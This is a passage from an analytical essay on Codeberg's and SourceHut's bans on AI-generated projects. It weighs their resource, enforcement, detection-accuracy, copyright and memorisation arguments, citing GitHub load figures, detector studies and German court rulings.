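To reduce the manual work, Codeberg planned to raise many users' limits automatically, based on the age of an account, contributions to well-known projects, and the popularity of the user's own projects. These criteria are imperfect, and a newcomer with a large project would still have to ask for a higher limit. But they are better evidence of whether anyone uses or cares for a project than the share of code an LLM wrote. Codeberg could use them to refuse extra storage and build time to a project with one developer and no users, without asking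 how that developer works. This would be simpler than マリウス's proposal and closer to the neutrality they wanted, but it would not satisfy members who object to hosting generated software however little space it takes.

### What Codeberg has reported about its load

The possible savings from either a quota or a ban depend on the resources generated projects use, and Codeberg has published little about that. Its most precise figure is for hardware. Codeberg says a type of drive that once cost €700 now costs €3,700 and is often out of stock. The €3,000 increase equals a year's minimum fees from 125 members.

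In October 2024, Codeberg estimated that everything on its site would probably fit on a single 12 TB drive. But one cheap drive could not serve thousands of people at once, so Codeberg bought fast solid-state drives. It also needed more disks for duplicates and off-site backups, so each gigabyte that a project uploads takes up several gigabytes of storage.

Codeberg has described the crawlers' behaviour in detail but gave no traffic figures in its July announcement. Its earlier posts show that the site had other sources of strain too. In October 2024, it attributed most of a week's slowness and downtime to illegitimate traffic, including pirated content and excessive crawling. Seven months later, it complained that people were using its free website hosting to distribute pirated files, but it said that storage was "not an issue right now" and that the quotas were meant to keep the site sustainable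 as it grew.

Codeberg's claim about single-developer projects is the most relevant to the ban and the hardest to assess. Codeberg compared them with some of its largest community projects, which it praised for using little storage and CI/CD. Some large projects need only a few megabytes, so a project that uses "as much or even more" may not use much. The default quotas add up to only about 2.2 GiB. A project far above that must have received an exception, have uploaded its files before the limits applied, or belong to an account that the limits don't yet cover. Codeberg could withdraw any exception, or reduce the project's build time if that is mainly what it uses.

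Codeberg does not appear to have published the share of its storage or CI/CD that generated projects use, and it may not know. When it discussed its biggest repositories in 2024, it wrote "Honestly, we don't know" about what many of them were for. Some were obviously encrypted personal backups, and others came with no explanation. But Codeberg could show whether "ghost projects" are a growing problem without finding out who uses AI. It could publish the share of storage and build time that goes to projects with one contributor and hardly any users, and compare it with the share in 2024.

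### What a hosting ban could reduce

Removing generated projects would free disk space and build time and reduce download traffic, but the freed disk space might soon fill up again. Suppose these projects took up 10% of the disks and Codeberg's total storage grew by 50% a year. Removing all of them would postpone the next purchase of drives by about three months. The ban would save much more if generated projects caused most of the growth, and less if, as Codeberg has said, it tolerates small experiments and doesn't look for offenders.

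A ban can't lower drive prices or keep crawlers away, though it could slightly reduce the number of pages they open. Crawlers request old versions of every file, and a project with 200 files can have up to 100,000 of these pages after 500 commits and up to a million after 5,000. Agents that commit often therefore create more pages for crawlers to open, but Kissaki's remedy of hiding old versions from visitors without an account would help far more.

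### Agent-driven growth on GitHub

The only detailed numbers on how agents add to a forge's load come from GitHub, which is far larger than Codeberg. In October 2025 it began a plan to increase its capacity tenfold. By February 2026 it had decided that it needed to design for 30 times its current scale. In a post about its outages, GitHub (2026) said the main reason was a sharp rise in the use of coding agents since December 2025.

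GitHub had added 4 million processor cores and 160 petabytes of storage that year by late October, according to Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code required extra 4 million CPU*. That much storage would hold everything on Codeberg in 2024 more than 13,000 times over. Hüber's *GitHub*, a report for the German technology site ComputerBase, put commits in September 2026 at 7.4 billion, five times as many as a year earlier. Tom's Hardware reported a sixfold increase.

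The share of pull requests that began with an agent's draft also rose quickly, as EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests Started With an Agent's* (2026) reported. The table's earlier figure for new repositories comes from the rate of 230 a minute in GitHub's *What 986 million code pushes say about the developer workflow in 2025*.

| Activity on GitHub | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
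| New repositories per month | About 10 million (2025) | 20 million at the peak (by April 2026) |
| Pull requests started by agents | 17% (March 2026) | Over 40%, or 110 million (September 2026) |
| Commits per month | 1.2 to 1.5 billion (September 2025, calculated from the growth rates) | 7.4 billion (September 2026) |

The title of GitHub's 2025 article gives 986 million pushes for a whole year, fewer than the number of commits calculated for September 2025 alone. GitHub must have counted differently, so comparing that total with the 2026 figures would greatly exaggerate the growth.

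Agent-started pull requests rose about sixfold between March and September, from roughly 18 million to 110 million. Combined with the percentages, this suggests that agents started somewhat more than half of the additional pull requests. The rest came from people or from agents that left no mark. GitHub sells coding agents, so it benefits from making them look popular, but it also had to pay for the extra machines. These figures are good evidence that agents can greatly increase the load on a forge.

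They are weaker evidence about abandoned one-person projects. GitHub found it easier to cope with the growing number of repositories than with the rise of very large ones, some of which receive thousands of pull requests a day. These very large repositories are busy shared projects, the opposite of what Codeberg complained about. Agents also didn't directly cause the two incidents that prompted GitHub's post. One was a fault in how it merged changes, and the other was an overloaded search system, probably the result of a botnet attack.

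Codeberg has few servers and new drives are expensive, so even a small part of this growth would strain it. That is a good reason to act before the load becomes unmanageable, though Codeberg could do that with stricter quotas instead of a ban.

### Who left

Helium is the best-known project to withdraw something from Codeberg after the vote. Sudhanshu K linked the removal of its mirrors in August to both the AI and cryptocurrency clauses. Helium is not known to have explained the removal. The browser, which builds on the same open-source code as Google Chrome, promises "no cryptocurrency, no AI, and no bloat", according to Techlore's *Helium Browser Review*. In July, Helium (2026) said all of its source code was public and under a copyleft licence. Neither clause obviously applies to such a browser. Its developers may have acted out of principle, or may have worried about how Codeberg would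 treat code written with AI tools.

Helium's departure did Codeberg little harm and even freed some storage, because Helium removed only copies. If マリウス left, Codeberg would lose a developer who published hand-written software there, the kind of work it wants to host.

Other projects arrived after the vote, including the Haskell installer GHCup and a related program, GHCup-GTK, whose maintainers announced its move in *Haskell on Codeberg*. Another participant in that discussion had already left GitHub for their own server and considered Codeberg suitable for a second copy. With the main copy on their own server, they would lose little if Codeberg later changed its rules. No count is known of the projects that joined or left Codeberg because of the AI clause, and these few cases are not enough to tell whether the ban led to a net gain or loss of projects.

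## Whether anyone can tell that a project is mostly AI-written

Codeberg's ban and the restricted tier that マリウス proposed both depend on someone knowing how much of a project an LLM wrote. Git records which account made each change and when, but not whether a person or a program wrote it. Moderators therefore have to decide how to measure the LLM's share and then find evidence for it.

### Three measures of one project

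Suppose a project has 10,000 lines of code. A coding agent wrote the first version of 6,000 of them, and a person later rewrote 2,000 of those. The project has 100 commits, and 70 of them name the agent.

| Measure | Calculation | AI share |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the first version of each line | 6,000 of 10,000 lines | 60% |
| Who last changed each line | 4,000 of 10,000 lines | 40% |
| Whose name is on each commit | 70 of 100 commits | 70% |

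The AI clause covers projects that "mostly consist of" generated code, which suggests counting the code as it stands now. The 40% figure fits that wording best, so the project could stay. But this measure is easy to manipulate. Git credits a line to the last commit that changed it, so a person who runs a formatting program over the agent's 4,000 lines can get credit for many of them without reading any.

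The result also depends on what counts as code. If 3,000 of the agent's 4,000 remaining lines are automated tests and the person wrote no tests, the agent's share of the program itself is 1,000 lines out of 7,000, or 14%. Codeberg has not said whether tests count, or which of the three measures it would use.

Ronacher, who would have preferred a stricter policy, could not say what percentage of his own recent projects was AI-written, even though he remembers how he worked. A moderator without that memory has to infer how a project was written from whatever evidence is left.

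### The traces a moderator can see

Signatures in commits are the most direct evidence. Claude Code normally adds a line to each commit it makes, naming Claude as co-author. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) counted almost 7.8 million such commits by 185,517 people in 13 months. A signature is good evidence that an agent took part, but it doesn't show how much the agent did. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) points out that the agent may have made the commit by itself, or the developer may have supervised and edited the work.

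A missing signature is much weaker evidence. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Agent or Human?* that Claude Code's users can replace the line with any text and that Cursor's users can switch theirs off. Microsoft changed the default setting for crediting Copilot in three consecutive releases of its code editor, Visual Studio Code. The share of a project's commits credited to AI could therefore rise or fall sharply because a company changed a default, even if the developer's way of working stayed the same.

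Instruction files such as AGENTS.md show that someone prepared a project for agents. Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, checked 22,854 popular and active GitHub repositories in October and found AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md in 26.3% of them. Among the 89 with the most stars, the share was 59.6%. Many of these are established projects with large communities, which Codeberg says it is unlikely to touch, so the file is a poor sign that a project is one Codeberg wants to exclude. Some prepared projects also have no visible agent commits. *A Dataset of Agentic AI Coding Tool Configurations* (2026) found such commits in 3,392 (72%) of 4,738 repositories with agent configuration. Developers of the other 28% may have hidden the agent's work or never let it commit anything.

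A moderator might also look at the timing of commits. A programmer would struggle to type forty large changes in one evening. But someone who worked on a private copy for a year may upload everything at once, and Git lets people set the date of a commit. Horikawa and colleagues did not give their detectors timing information, so their results don't show how useful it is.

The author's own statement is often the best evidence. Someone who writes in a README that Claude generated the whole program has little reason to lie, especially on a site that bans such programs. A denial is weaker evidence, and even an honest author may not know what percentage of the project is AI-generated.

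Finally, one participant in *Codeberg new LLM policy* thought people could spot "blatant slop" at a glance, describing commit messages and READMEs full of emoji that promised improvements the code did not contain. That is plausible, but it catches only careless developers, since anyone who deletes the emoji and writes a plain README can publish the same code unnoticed.

### How well detectors work on mixed code

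Automatic detectors are meant to replace this guesswork with a score. Some measure how predictable code is to an LLM, on the theory that LLMs write more predictable code than people do. Others are trained on code that researchers have labelled as human-written or machine-written.

Detectors of AI-written code do best when either a person or an LLM wrote all of it. *Droid* (2025), which introduced a large collection of labelled code and two detectors trained on it, reports that most existing detectors struggled with code that an LLM had revised and were almost unusable on generated code that someone had deliberately made to look human.

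Real projects often mix human-written and AI-generated code within a file. In *HybridCodeAuthorship*, Patterson, Wang and Faulkner (2026) imitated this using 4,814 Python files from a collection published in 2019, before modern coding assistants. An LLM chose parts of each file, replaced them with short descriptions, and then wrote new code to match. The share it was asked to replace ranged from 10% to 100%. The researchers tested two detectors on identifying the generated lines, and the better one reached an F1 score of 0.56, where a perfect score is 1. F1 combines the share of generated lines that a detector finds with the share of lines it flags that are actually generated.

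Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) did somewhat better in *From Tokens to Files*. They trained two versions of the same small language model, one on human files and one on machine-written files. For each word or symbol in a new file, their detector compares the probabilities the two versions assign to it, then combines the results for neighbouring lines. The detector scored 0.625 on Patterson and colleagues' files without being trained on them.

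Xu and colleagues tested the detector on their own files, setting it to wrongly flag no more than 1% of human-written files. It then detected 48% of files with AI code on average, but the rate differed greatly between kinds of file. The scores below come from one version of the detector. Each score is the average of the F1 scores for recognising AI files and human files. A perfect detector would score 100, and one that labelled every file human-written would score between 33 and 40.

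| How the LLM produced the code | Score |
|---|---|
| Wrote a whole file from a description (models the detector had not seen before) | 91 |
| Saw a human-written file and wrote its own version | 83 |
| Revised parts of a human-written file | 63 |
| Completed a file that a person had begun | 61 |
| Filled gaps inside a human-written file | 50 |

A project that an agent wrote from start to finish should contain many files of the kind that is easiest to detect, which partly helps Codeberg. The detector also wrongly flagged only 0.55% to 0.81% of 19,445 files from repositories created before 2022. At that rate, a hand-written project with 200 files would still have one or two flagged files on average, so a single flagged file is no reason to suspect the whole project.

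The detector looks for files in which an LLM wrote *any* part, while Codeberg's rule depends on how much it wrote. Adding up flagged lines doesn't solve this, because a mostly generated project can have the same share of flagged lines as one that isn't. Suppose a detector finds half of an agent's lines and wrongly flags 10% of a person's. If the agent wrote 60% of a project, the detector flags 34% of the lines. It also flags 34% if a different agent, with a more recognisable style, wrote 40% of a project and the detector finds 70% of that agent's lines. A moderator could correct for this only by knowing which model the developer used and how heavily they edited its output.

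### Detection in real repositories

Horikawa and colleagues tested detectors on real work and found detection harder there. They collected about 7.8 million commits from 1,226 GitHub repositories and labelled those with a signature from any of five coding agents. They then removed the signatures and asked whether a detector could still find those commits in repositories it had not seen.

The best detectors reached an AUC of 0.859, where 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin. This means they had an 85.9% chance of giving a randomly chosen agent commit a higher score than a randomly chosen human one. But only 5.9% of the commits in the test were signed by agents, or 590 in every 10,000. The most precise detector would find 293 of those 590 and also flag about 590 human commits, so two out of three of its flags would be wrong.

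The detector relied mostly on wordiness. In a typical repository, the median commit message was 73 words for Claude Code and 10 for people. A detector given only the message length and the number of changed lines and files scored 0.789, almost the same as one with 32 features (0.792). When the researchers compared Claude Code's commits with human commits of similar size from the same repository and month, the 32-feature detector's score fell to 0.543, close to chance. An agent's user could therefore evade much of the detection by asking for short messages. A person who writes long, careful messages would look like an agent in every commit, so checking more of their commits would not correct the mistake.

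A newer LLM, OpenAI's gpt-6-sol, did not solve the problem either. After seeing 16 examples, it scored 0.802 on a smaller test with equal numbers of agent and human commits, similar to the simpler methods. Detectors can also perform worse as agents' commits change. One trained on earlier commits fell from 0.83 to 0.61 on Copilot's commits within ten months, when fewer of them carried a standard template, though its performance later recovered.

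The researchers counted a commit as "human" if it had no recognised signature, and some of those commits must be unsigned agent work. Some apparent false accusations were therefore probably correct, and the detectors may be more precise than the reported figures. Nobody can tell how much more precise without knowing who wrote those commits, and a Codeberg moderator looking at an unsigned commit doesn't know who wrote it either.

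### Why a good detector can still accuse many innocent people

A hypothetical, much better detector that judges whole projects might catch 90% of the mostly AI-written ones and wrongly flag only 5% of the rest. If 100 of 1,000 projects were mostly AI-written, it would correctly flag 90 and miss 10. It would also wrongly flag 45 of the other 900. One in three flagged projects would be flagged wrongly, even though the detector makes few mistakes, because there are nine times as many projects that aren't mostly AI-written as projects that are.

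The balance changes with the number of AI-written projects:

| Mostly AI-written, out of 1,000 | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of accusations that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 49 | 73% |
| 100 | 90 | 45 | 33% |
| 500 | 450 | 25 | 5% |

Nobody has published the share of Codeberg projects that are mostly AI-written. If it were 10%, scanning all 300,000 repositories with this detector would flag 40,500 projects, 13,500 of them wrongly. Checking each flagged project for ten minutes would take 6,750 hours, or about four years of full-time work for one person. Codeberg's decision not to spend much time or money on scanning is therefore sensible, and fairer to its users.

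The same arithmetic is a reason to judge cases individually. If moderators look only at projects that use a lot of build time and have no visible users, perhaps half of those projects are mostly generated, as in the last row of the table. A moderator who also finds agent signatures and asks the owner how the project came about should make few mistakes. This works less well if cases come mainly from complaints, as some people in the Zig forum expected, because a complaint may show only that somebody dislikes the owner or the style of the README.

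Codeberg's informal guidelines also help. In practice, they let moderators avoid judging whether a project is mostly AI-generated, because they rely largely on things a moderator can check. Codeberg can see how much storage and build time a project uses on its servers, and bug reports and discussions show whether the project has a community. A history from before LLMs is better proof of human work than any detector result, but only older projects have one.

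### How a false accusation happens

A dispute over a free media player shows how hard it can be to tell whether AI wrote a contribution. Someone proposed a change that affected 95 files and added 8,770 lines. The maintainer closed it as probably AI-generated, and more than 240 users endorsed the maintainer's comment. The contributor said they had used AI only for autocompletion, and the commits had no agent signature. Horikawa and colleagues, who describe the case, did not take a side, because the evidence fits both accounts. The maintainer could reasonably have refused the change for its size alone, without accusing the contributor of anything.

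Good code can also raise suspicion of AI use. *AICD Bench* (2026), a test for code detectors, gives an LLM judge instructions that list descriptive names, consistent formatting and thorough handling of unusual cases as possible signs of AI, and unfinished notes and small inconsistencies as signs of a person. But many programmers format all their code automatically, and most teams want their members to handle unusual cases. In *Changes to Godot Contribution Policies*, a forum discussion about a free game engine, one participant complained that AI checkers flag code for being clean and well organised. One comment doesn't show how often this happens, but the traits it mentions are similar to those *AICD Bench* lists as possible signs of AI.

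Detectors for ordinary prose have a similar weakness, which matters because people on a forge also write bug reports and documentation. *Style as a Confound* (2026) compared 135,389 documents before and after professional editing. Detectors differed widely in how often they flagged the same human-written texts, and some gave edited texts higher AI scores while others gave them lower ones. Some detectors could therefore be more likely to flag a contributor's writing after a friend corrects the English.

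Codeberg's complaint that honest contributors face accusations is therefore credible. But under its rule, an accusation that once led to an unpleasant comment can now lead to a project's removal. Neither Codeberg nor SourceHut explained in its announcement how an owner could contest a mistaken finding.

### SourceHut's stricter rule

SourceHut's rule, announced on 27 August 2026 and in force for new projects since 10 September, does not use the word "mostly". It prohibits "original content written with or which facilitates the use of LLMs" or other generative AI. This covers AI-assisted as well as fully generated work, including code, artwork and messages. Under the same rule, SourceHut no longer welcomes software that has generative AI features or directly enables the use of generative AI, even if a person wrote every line, whereas Codeberg's clause permits such software.

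The main exception comes from the word "original", which lets people keep mirrors of large projects that accept AI code, such as Linux. Codeberg discourages private use of LLMs, for example to review one's work or look for security problems, but allows it when the developer then writes the code.

SourceHut said it would not use detection software or look for hidden AI use, but it will suspend people it catches lying. It compared this honour system to its financial aid, which it grants without asking for proof of need.

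SourceHut's reasons were mainly ethical and political. Its founder, Drew DeVault, conceded that LLMs find real bugs, including security bugs, and that many programmers report good results. But he compared them to petrol cars, which are also useful but which most people want to replace because of the climate. He expected planned AI infrastructure to need as much electricity as India, which would use up green energy that other industries need or create demand for new fossil fuels. He also objected to the low pay and poor conditions of people who prepare training data, and to governments' use of AI in surveillance and deportations. He thought programmers could do more by changing the institutions they run than by changing personal habits, such as taking shorter showers.

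One small forge can't noticeably change the demand for electricity, and DeVault described the rule only as a "small contribution". But his reasons suit an honour system better than Codeberg's do. Publishing the rule is largely enough to take a public position and offer a home to people who share it. To recover disk space, Codeberg has to find the projects that are filling it.

SourceHut reported broad support from its mailing-list discussion but published no count, and the people on a forge's mailing list are probably among its most committed users. Hårek, a user who learned of the rule only after it was announced, described in *Goodbye SourceHut* using LLMs for routine programming work, proofreading and planning migrations. Some of this was still allowed, but Hårek left after years of recommending SourceHut to others, to avoid having to "second-guess where the line is" with every change.

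### Whether a total ban is easier to enforce

A total ban does make some decisions easier. The invented 10,000-line project breaks SourceHut's rule whether its AI-written share is measured as 40%, 60% or 70%. One honest agent signature on original work is enough to show a violation, whereas Codeberg would have to ask about the other commits. The half of the rule that concerns AI features is even easier to apply, since a moderator can read the program and see whether it calls an LLM.

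Violations of a total ban are harder to find than violations of a ban on mostly generated projects. A total ban covers even a single generated function in a hand-written file, the kind of code that Xu and colleagues' detector was worst at recognising. It also covers many more projects, so a host that doesn't search for violations will miss more of them. And a maintainer who unknowingly accepts a generated contribution can put a whole project in violation, whereas under Codeberg's clause the same contribution matters only if it is very large.

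A total ban doesn't remove every doubtful case either. Suppose a developer uses an LLM to review a function, and the output identifies a mistake and includes three replacement lines. Retyping those lines hardly makes them the developer's own, but using the advice to write a different correction seems to be allowed. Only the developer knows which happened. SourceHut's rule is easier to state than Codeberg's and easier to apply to someone who admits using AI, but no easier to enforce against someone who doesn't.

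Some supporters of total bans accept that the bans cannot be enforced. Jordan Petridis, a contributor to the Linux desktop GNOME, proposed barring LLMs from everything submitted to the project or hosted on its servers. Petridis (2026) wrote in *The GNOME LLM Policy That I Want* that the purpose was to shape social norms, and answered the question of how to enforce the ban with "You can not." Petridis still wanted GNOME to be able to ask people for proof, and suggested that contributors must be able to explain their changes and show that they understand the problem. A short conversation like this is probably more useful than a detector, but it tests understanding instead of authorship. Someone who has read every line of an agent's work could pass, and someone who wrote a difficult function by hand five years ago might not remember how it works.

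### Deterrence and concealment

A rule can change what people do even if nobody enforces it. Hårek left without any moderator asking a question, and some people in the Zig forum expected Codeberg's rule to have this effect. Such deterrence takes a host almost no work, which is attractive to one with two part-time employees. Others in the forum valued the rule because it gives moderators a reason to remove a troublesome project without having to argue about it.

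But it works mainly on people who respect the rules. Someone who cares only about keeping a free host will weigh the trouble of moving against the small risk of discovery, and switch off the agent's signature. If many people do this, the agent users who remain will mostly be hiding their use, and moderators will lose the signatures they most need. Horikawa and colleagues recommend that agents record their part at the time of each commit, because no later analysis can recover a missing signature. A host that may remove a project because of its signatures gives developers a reason to turn that record off.

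Developers sometimes conceal AI use for reasons other than bans. Zarzycki found that among instruction files with rules on commit messages, 7.4% told agents not to credit AI and only 3.5% required them to. Some of these projects may dislike advertising or clutter, or want a person to take responsibility for every change. Among files with rules on pull request descriptions, more required disclosure (5.7%) than prohibited it (1.9%). Many developers seem willing to tell a reviewer about AI use without recording it in each commit.

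How a community responds when people disclose AI use matters too. In a discussion on a Haskell mailing list, Moritz (2026) observed that if a project disapproves of work made with AI even when the contributor meets every condition, a required disclosure no longer simply records where the contribution came from, but marks it as made by a method the project doesn't fully accept. One of the Godot commenters recommended staying kind to anyone who discloses honestly. Godot's new asset store, where people share add-ons for the engine, has a field for declaring AI use.

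SourceHut's promise not to punish earlier AI use makes it safer for users to disclose it, but anyone who wants to keep using AI openly must leave. On Codeberg, an honest README could help a moderator classify a project as unwelcome, while hiding AI use carries no announced penalty. Codeberg could encourage disclosure by promising never to remove a project because of a declaration alone, and by acting only when the project also wastes resources or has been abandoned. Moderators could then use signatures to understand a project, and its owner would have less reason to delete them.

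## The copyright and security reasons

If a README states that a coding agent wrote the whole program, a Codeberg moderator can apply the AI clause without guessing how the program was written. The clause's stated objection to such programs is that mostly generated projects have an unclear copyright status and few safeguards against harmful code.

"Unclear copyright status" could mean that nobody owns the code and so nobody can license it, that the code copies someone else's work, or that Codeberg could be liable for hosting it. A rule that helps with one of these problems may not help with the others.

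### Whether anyone owns generated code

The U.S. Copyright Office gave the most detailed official answer in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (2025), concluding that copyright doesn't cover material generated entirely by AI. It does cover what a person wrote, their creative changes to generated material, and their creative choices in selecting and arranging it. Copyright can therefore cover part of a work, and the Office had already registered hundreds of works containing some AI material.

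In the Office's view, prompts alone don't make someone an author, because they convey ideas and the AI system determines how those ideas are expressed. The Office tested this by prompting Google's Gemini for a picture of a cat in glasses and a robe, smoking a pipe and reading the Sunday newspaper. Gemini's output filled in the breed and the pose, which the prompt didn't specify, and added a human hand to hold the newspaper. The same prompt later produced a very different cat. The Office compared each new attempt to rolling the dice again, and revising a prompt hundreds of times doesn't help, because copyright rewards authorship rather than effort.

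In the earlier example, an agent wrote 9,000 lines of a 10,000-line backup program. By this reasoning, the developer owns the other 1,000 lines and perhaps the creative arrangement of the whole. Reading and testing the agent's code does not give the developer copyright in it, however much that work helps users. If the developer had given the agent a hand-written draft to improve, they would still own any parts of the draft that remained recognisable.

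The Office limited its conclusion to the technology of January 2025 and accepted that future systems might give users enough control. A coding agent that follows a long specification leaves less to chance than an image generator. But it still chooses names, structure and wording, and two runs usually produce two different programs, so the conclusion probably holds for most projects built by prompting.

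German law seems to lead to the same result. The Copyright Act protects only "personal intellectual creations". Its software section, which implements an EU directive, requires a program to be its author's own intellectual creation, and neither provision specifies a percentage.

AI companies' contracts can't give users a copyright that never existed. The Apache Software Foundation's *Generative tooling terms reviewed* examines these contracts tool by tool for the foundation's free-software projects. As of its August 2026 check, Amazon treated the output of its coding assistant as the customer's content, and Anthropic assigned to customers any right it had in Claude's output on Google's cloud. Such terms stop the company from claiming the code later.

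### What a copyleft licence loses

Doubt about who owns the code is mostly harmless to a program's users. Code that nobody owns is in the public domain, so they already have the freedoms that a free licence is supposed to guarantee. A developer who puts a permissive licence on such code loses little, since these licences require little more than a notice naming the author.

Copyleft is different because it relies on the copyright holder's power to refuse permission. If a company distributes a modified GPL program but keeps the source secret, it does so without permission, and the copyright holder can sue. If nobody holds the copyright, the company needs no permission and can keep the source secret. It could take the 9,000 generated lines of the backup program, replace the developer's 1,000 with its own, and sell the result as a closed product.

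In the forum thread *Codeberg seems to ban vibecoded Projects; reason might be german copyright law*, one participant suggested that the word "mostly" is in the ban to ensure each project contains enough human work for the uploader to hold the copyright under German law. The more of a program people wrote, the more a company would have to replace before it could ignore the licence.

But copyright law doesn't treat a project differently once more than half of it is generated. A project that is 40% generated meets Codeberg's rule even if the generated part is the valuable part, such as a game's engine. The rule also excludes mostly generated projects with permissive licences, which have almost nothing to lose from doubts about ownership. Those doubts are a better reason to ask copyleft developers to mark the generated parts, so that others know which code the licence covers. Maintainers would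 probably find this useful. In *Common legal questions around LLMs?*, a thread for questions to a lawyer, a Haskell developer asked what happens when only some parts of a program are under copyright.

### How often models copy existing code

Generated code may also belong to somebody else. LLMs can memorise parts of the code they learn from and repeat them without naming the source. Both sides of the debate over Codeberg's ban have cited a figure of 0.88% to 2.01% of outputs. That figure, from *LiCoEval* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2024), describes something narrower than the share of ordinary AI output that copies existing code.

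The researchers took 4,187 Python functions that many projects had reused, half of them in 54 projects or more. They gave 14 models the beginning of each function, including its name, description and surrounding code, and asked them to write the rest. An answer counted as "strikingly similar" if it closely matched a fairly long and complex original and repeated at least one comment word for word. This strict test produced no false alarms when the researchers tried it on 10,000 functions that a model had never seen.

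The often-quoted range covers only the three models that were best at writing code. Across all 14 models, the rate ranged from zero to 2.17%. Together they produced 25 strikingly similar copies of copyleft code, with no more than six from any one model. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly named the licence for any of these copies, and it did so in two of its five cases.

These prompts were unusually likely to produce memorised code, because each was the opening of a popular function. Someone who asks an agent for a new feature doesn't give it that kind of cue. However, a strict test misses looser copying. The models are also long out of date, so the figure is mainly of historical interest.

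Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, used a better method on newer data. They tested four open models and counted a function as memorised only if a model could reproduce it after training on it and an earlier version of that model could not. This excludes code that any competent programmer would write the same way. The models reproduced 0.3% to 1.0% of the functions almost word for word.

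The models reproduced the behaviour of another 0.3% to 3.4% in code that looked different. One model, trained on a function with fixed values for particular cities, wrote a restructured version that gave the same results in 80% of the tests. A developer who wants to keep an algorithm secret has reason to worry about this, but it isn't necessarily infringement. In a 2012 case between the software companies SAS Institute and World Programming, the EU's highest court ruled that copyright in a program doesn't cover what the program does. The lower figures are therefore more relevant to the question of infringement.

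Neither study tested the commercial agents that developers now use. Those agents might copy more, since Meeus and colleagues found that larger models memorise more, or they might copy less if their makers filter the output. Memorisation also depends on the type of text. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation* (2025) found that models memorised licences most readily, which appear in many projects and are meant to be copied.

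Even a low rate of copying can make a copy likely in a large project. If each generated function has a 1 in 200 chance of being copied, a project with 500 of them has a 92% chance of containing at least one copy. At 1 in 10,000, the chance is 5%. The risk depends on the amount of generated code in a project, but the clause limits only its share of the project. A 10,000-line program with 4,000 generated lines is more likely to contain a copy than a 300-line script that an agent wrote entirely, yet Codeberg permits the program and forbids the script.

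Checking the code addresses the problem more directly. OpenChain's *How big is the risk of using LLM-generated code* (2025) announced a talk on using SCANOSS, a scanning tool, to compare LLM output with existing open-source code. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) describes a way to search very large collections for the likely source of a piece of code. A match doesn't prove infringement, but the developer then knows which licence to read. Such a check would also catch a function that a person copied from someone else's code.

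### What the Munich court decided

German judges have begun to rule on memorisation, though so far only in music. GEMA, which collects royalties for composers and lyricists, sued OpenAI over nine German song lyrics that ChatGPT could repeat. On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled largely in GEMA's favour. Meese (2025) explains in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* that the court held OpenAI made a copy both when its model memorised the lyrics and when the model delivered them to a user. An exception for text and data mining covered the preparation of training data but not the memorised lyrics.

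OpenAI argued that users alone are responsible for what they get ChatGPT to write. According to Thyagarajan's *ChatGPT output of song lyrics infringes copyright*, the court disagreed because the prompts had been simple. OpenAI appealed, and the database entry *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists the case as pending at a higher court.

The same regional court went further on 31 July 2026, when it ordered Suno, an American company whose software generates songs, to pay damages (Rath, *Klage der Gema*, 2026). The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) adds that the judges compared a model to an MP3 file, which loses some detail but still contains the song. A British court had reached the opposite conclusion about an image generator.

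If higher courts agree, these rulings make it easier to show that a model contains protected code. They protect developers less than they may seem to, because publishing an agent's output on a forge makes a new copy, whatever the AI company owes for the first one. *GEMA wins against OpenAI strengthening copyright in the age of AI*, by the German law firm Härting, warns that businesses using AI tools can also face injunctions and claims for damages. Under German law, a copyright holder can make someone stop publishing copied work even if that person didn't know it was copied, though damages require at least negligence.

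Lyrics are also a much clearer case than code. A famous verse has few sensible variations and is easy to recognise, whereas two programmers who never met may write nearly the same function because the task allows only a few good solutions.

### Whether Codeberg would be liable

The uploader is primarily responsible for copied code on Codeberg. Under Article 6 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a host isn't liable for illegal material that a user stores unless the host learns about it and fails to act quickly. Article 8 rules out any general duty to search for such material. The Act can also apply to non-profit sites. The European Commission has placed Wikipedia, for example, in the Act's most strictly regulated group.

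Another EU law, the 2019 Copyright Directive, makes large sharing sites such as YouTube responsible for what their users upload. It expressly exempts platforms for developing and sharing open-source software. Codeberg therefore has good legal protection as long as it responds to complaints. It can know that an agent wrote a project without knowing that the project infringes anyone's rights.

Some supporters of the ban fear that law firms could scan free software for copied passages and send its authors expensive warning letters, as German firms once did to people who shared films online. Courts can still order a host to remove material, and an association as small as Codeberg would struggle with hundreds of complaints even if it won every case. This is a reasonable worry about the future, but scanners would also find code copied by hand, so Codeberg needs a way to handle complaints with or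 without the ban. It could tighten its rules later if generated projects attracted most of the complaints.

The legal risk is greater for organisations that release software under their own name, as KDE does, than for Codeberg, which mostly stores other people's programs. In *Disallow or discourage use of "AI" tools*, developers of the KDE desktop argued over whether generated code could expose their German association, KDE e.V., to lawsuits.

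The Digital Services Act also makes the AI clause more work to enforce. Under Article 17, a host that removes a project for breaking its terms must give the owner specific reasons. If the owner disputed that the project was mostly AI-written, Codeberg would need to give some explanation. Codeberg is probably small enough to be exempt from a further duty to run a formal complaints system.

### Licence laundering and the chardet dispute

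In its announcement, Codeberg made a different accusation about copyright, "license laundering", in which someone has an LLM generate a new version of a copyleft program from its training data and publishes the result without the duty to share changes. SourceHut cited the Python library chardet as an example, accusing the project of using an LLM to get around copyleft.

Chardet guesses which character encoding a text file uses, so that a program can display accented letters or Chinese characters correctly. For years it was under the LGPL, a less strict version of the GPL that requires people to share changes to the library itself. In March 2026 its longtime maintainer, Dan Blanchard, released a complete rewrite made with Claude Code and put it under the permissive MIT licence. Mark Pilgrim, who created the library, objected that the maintainers had no right to change the licence.

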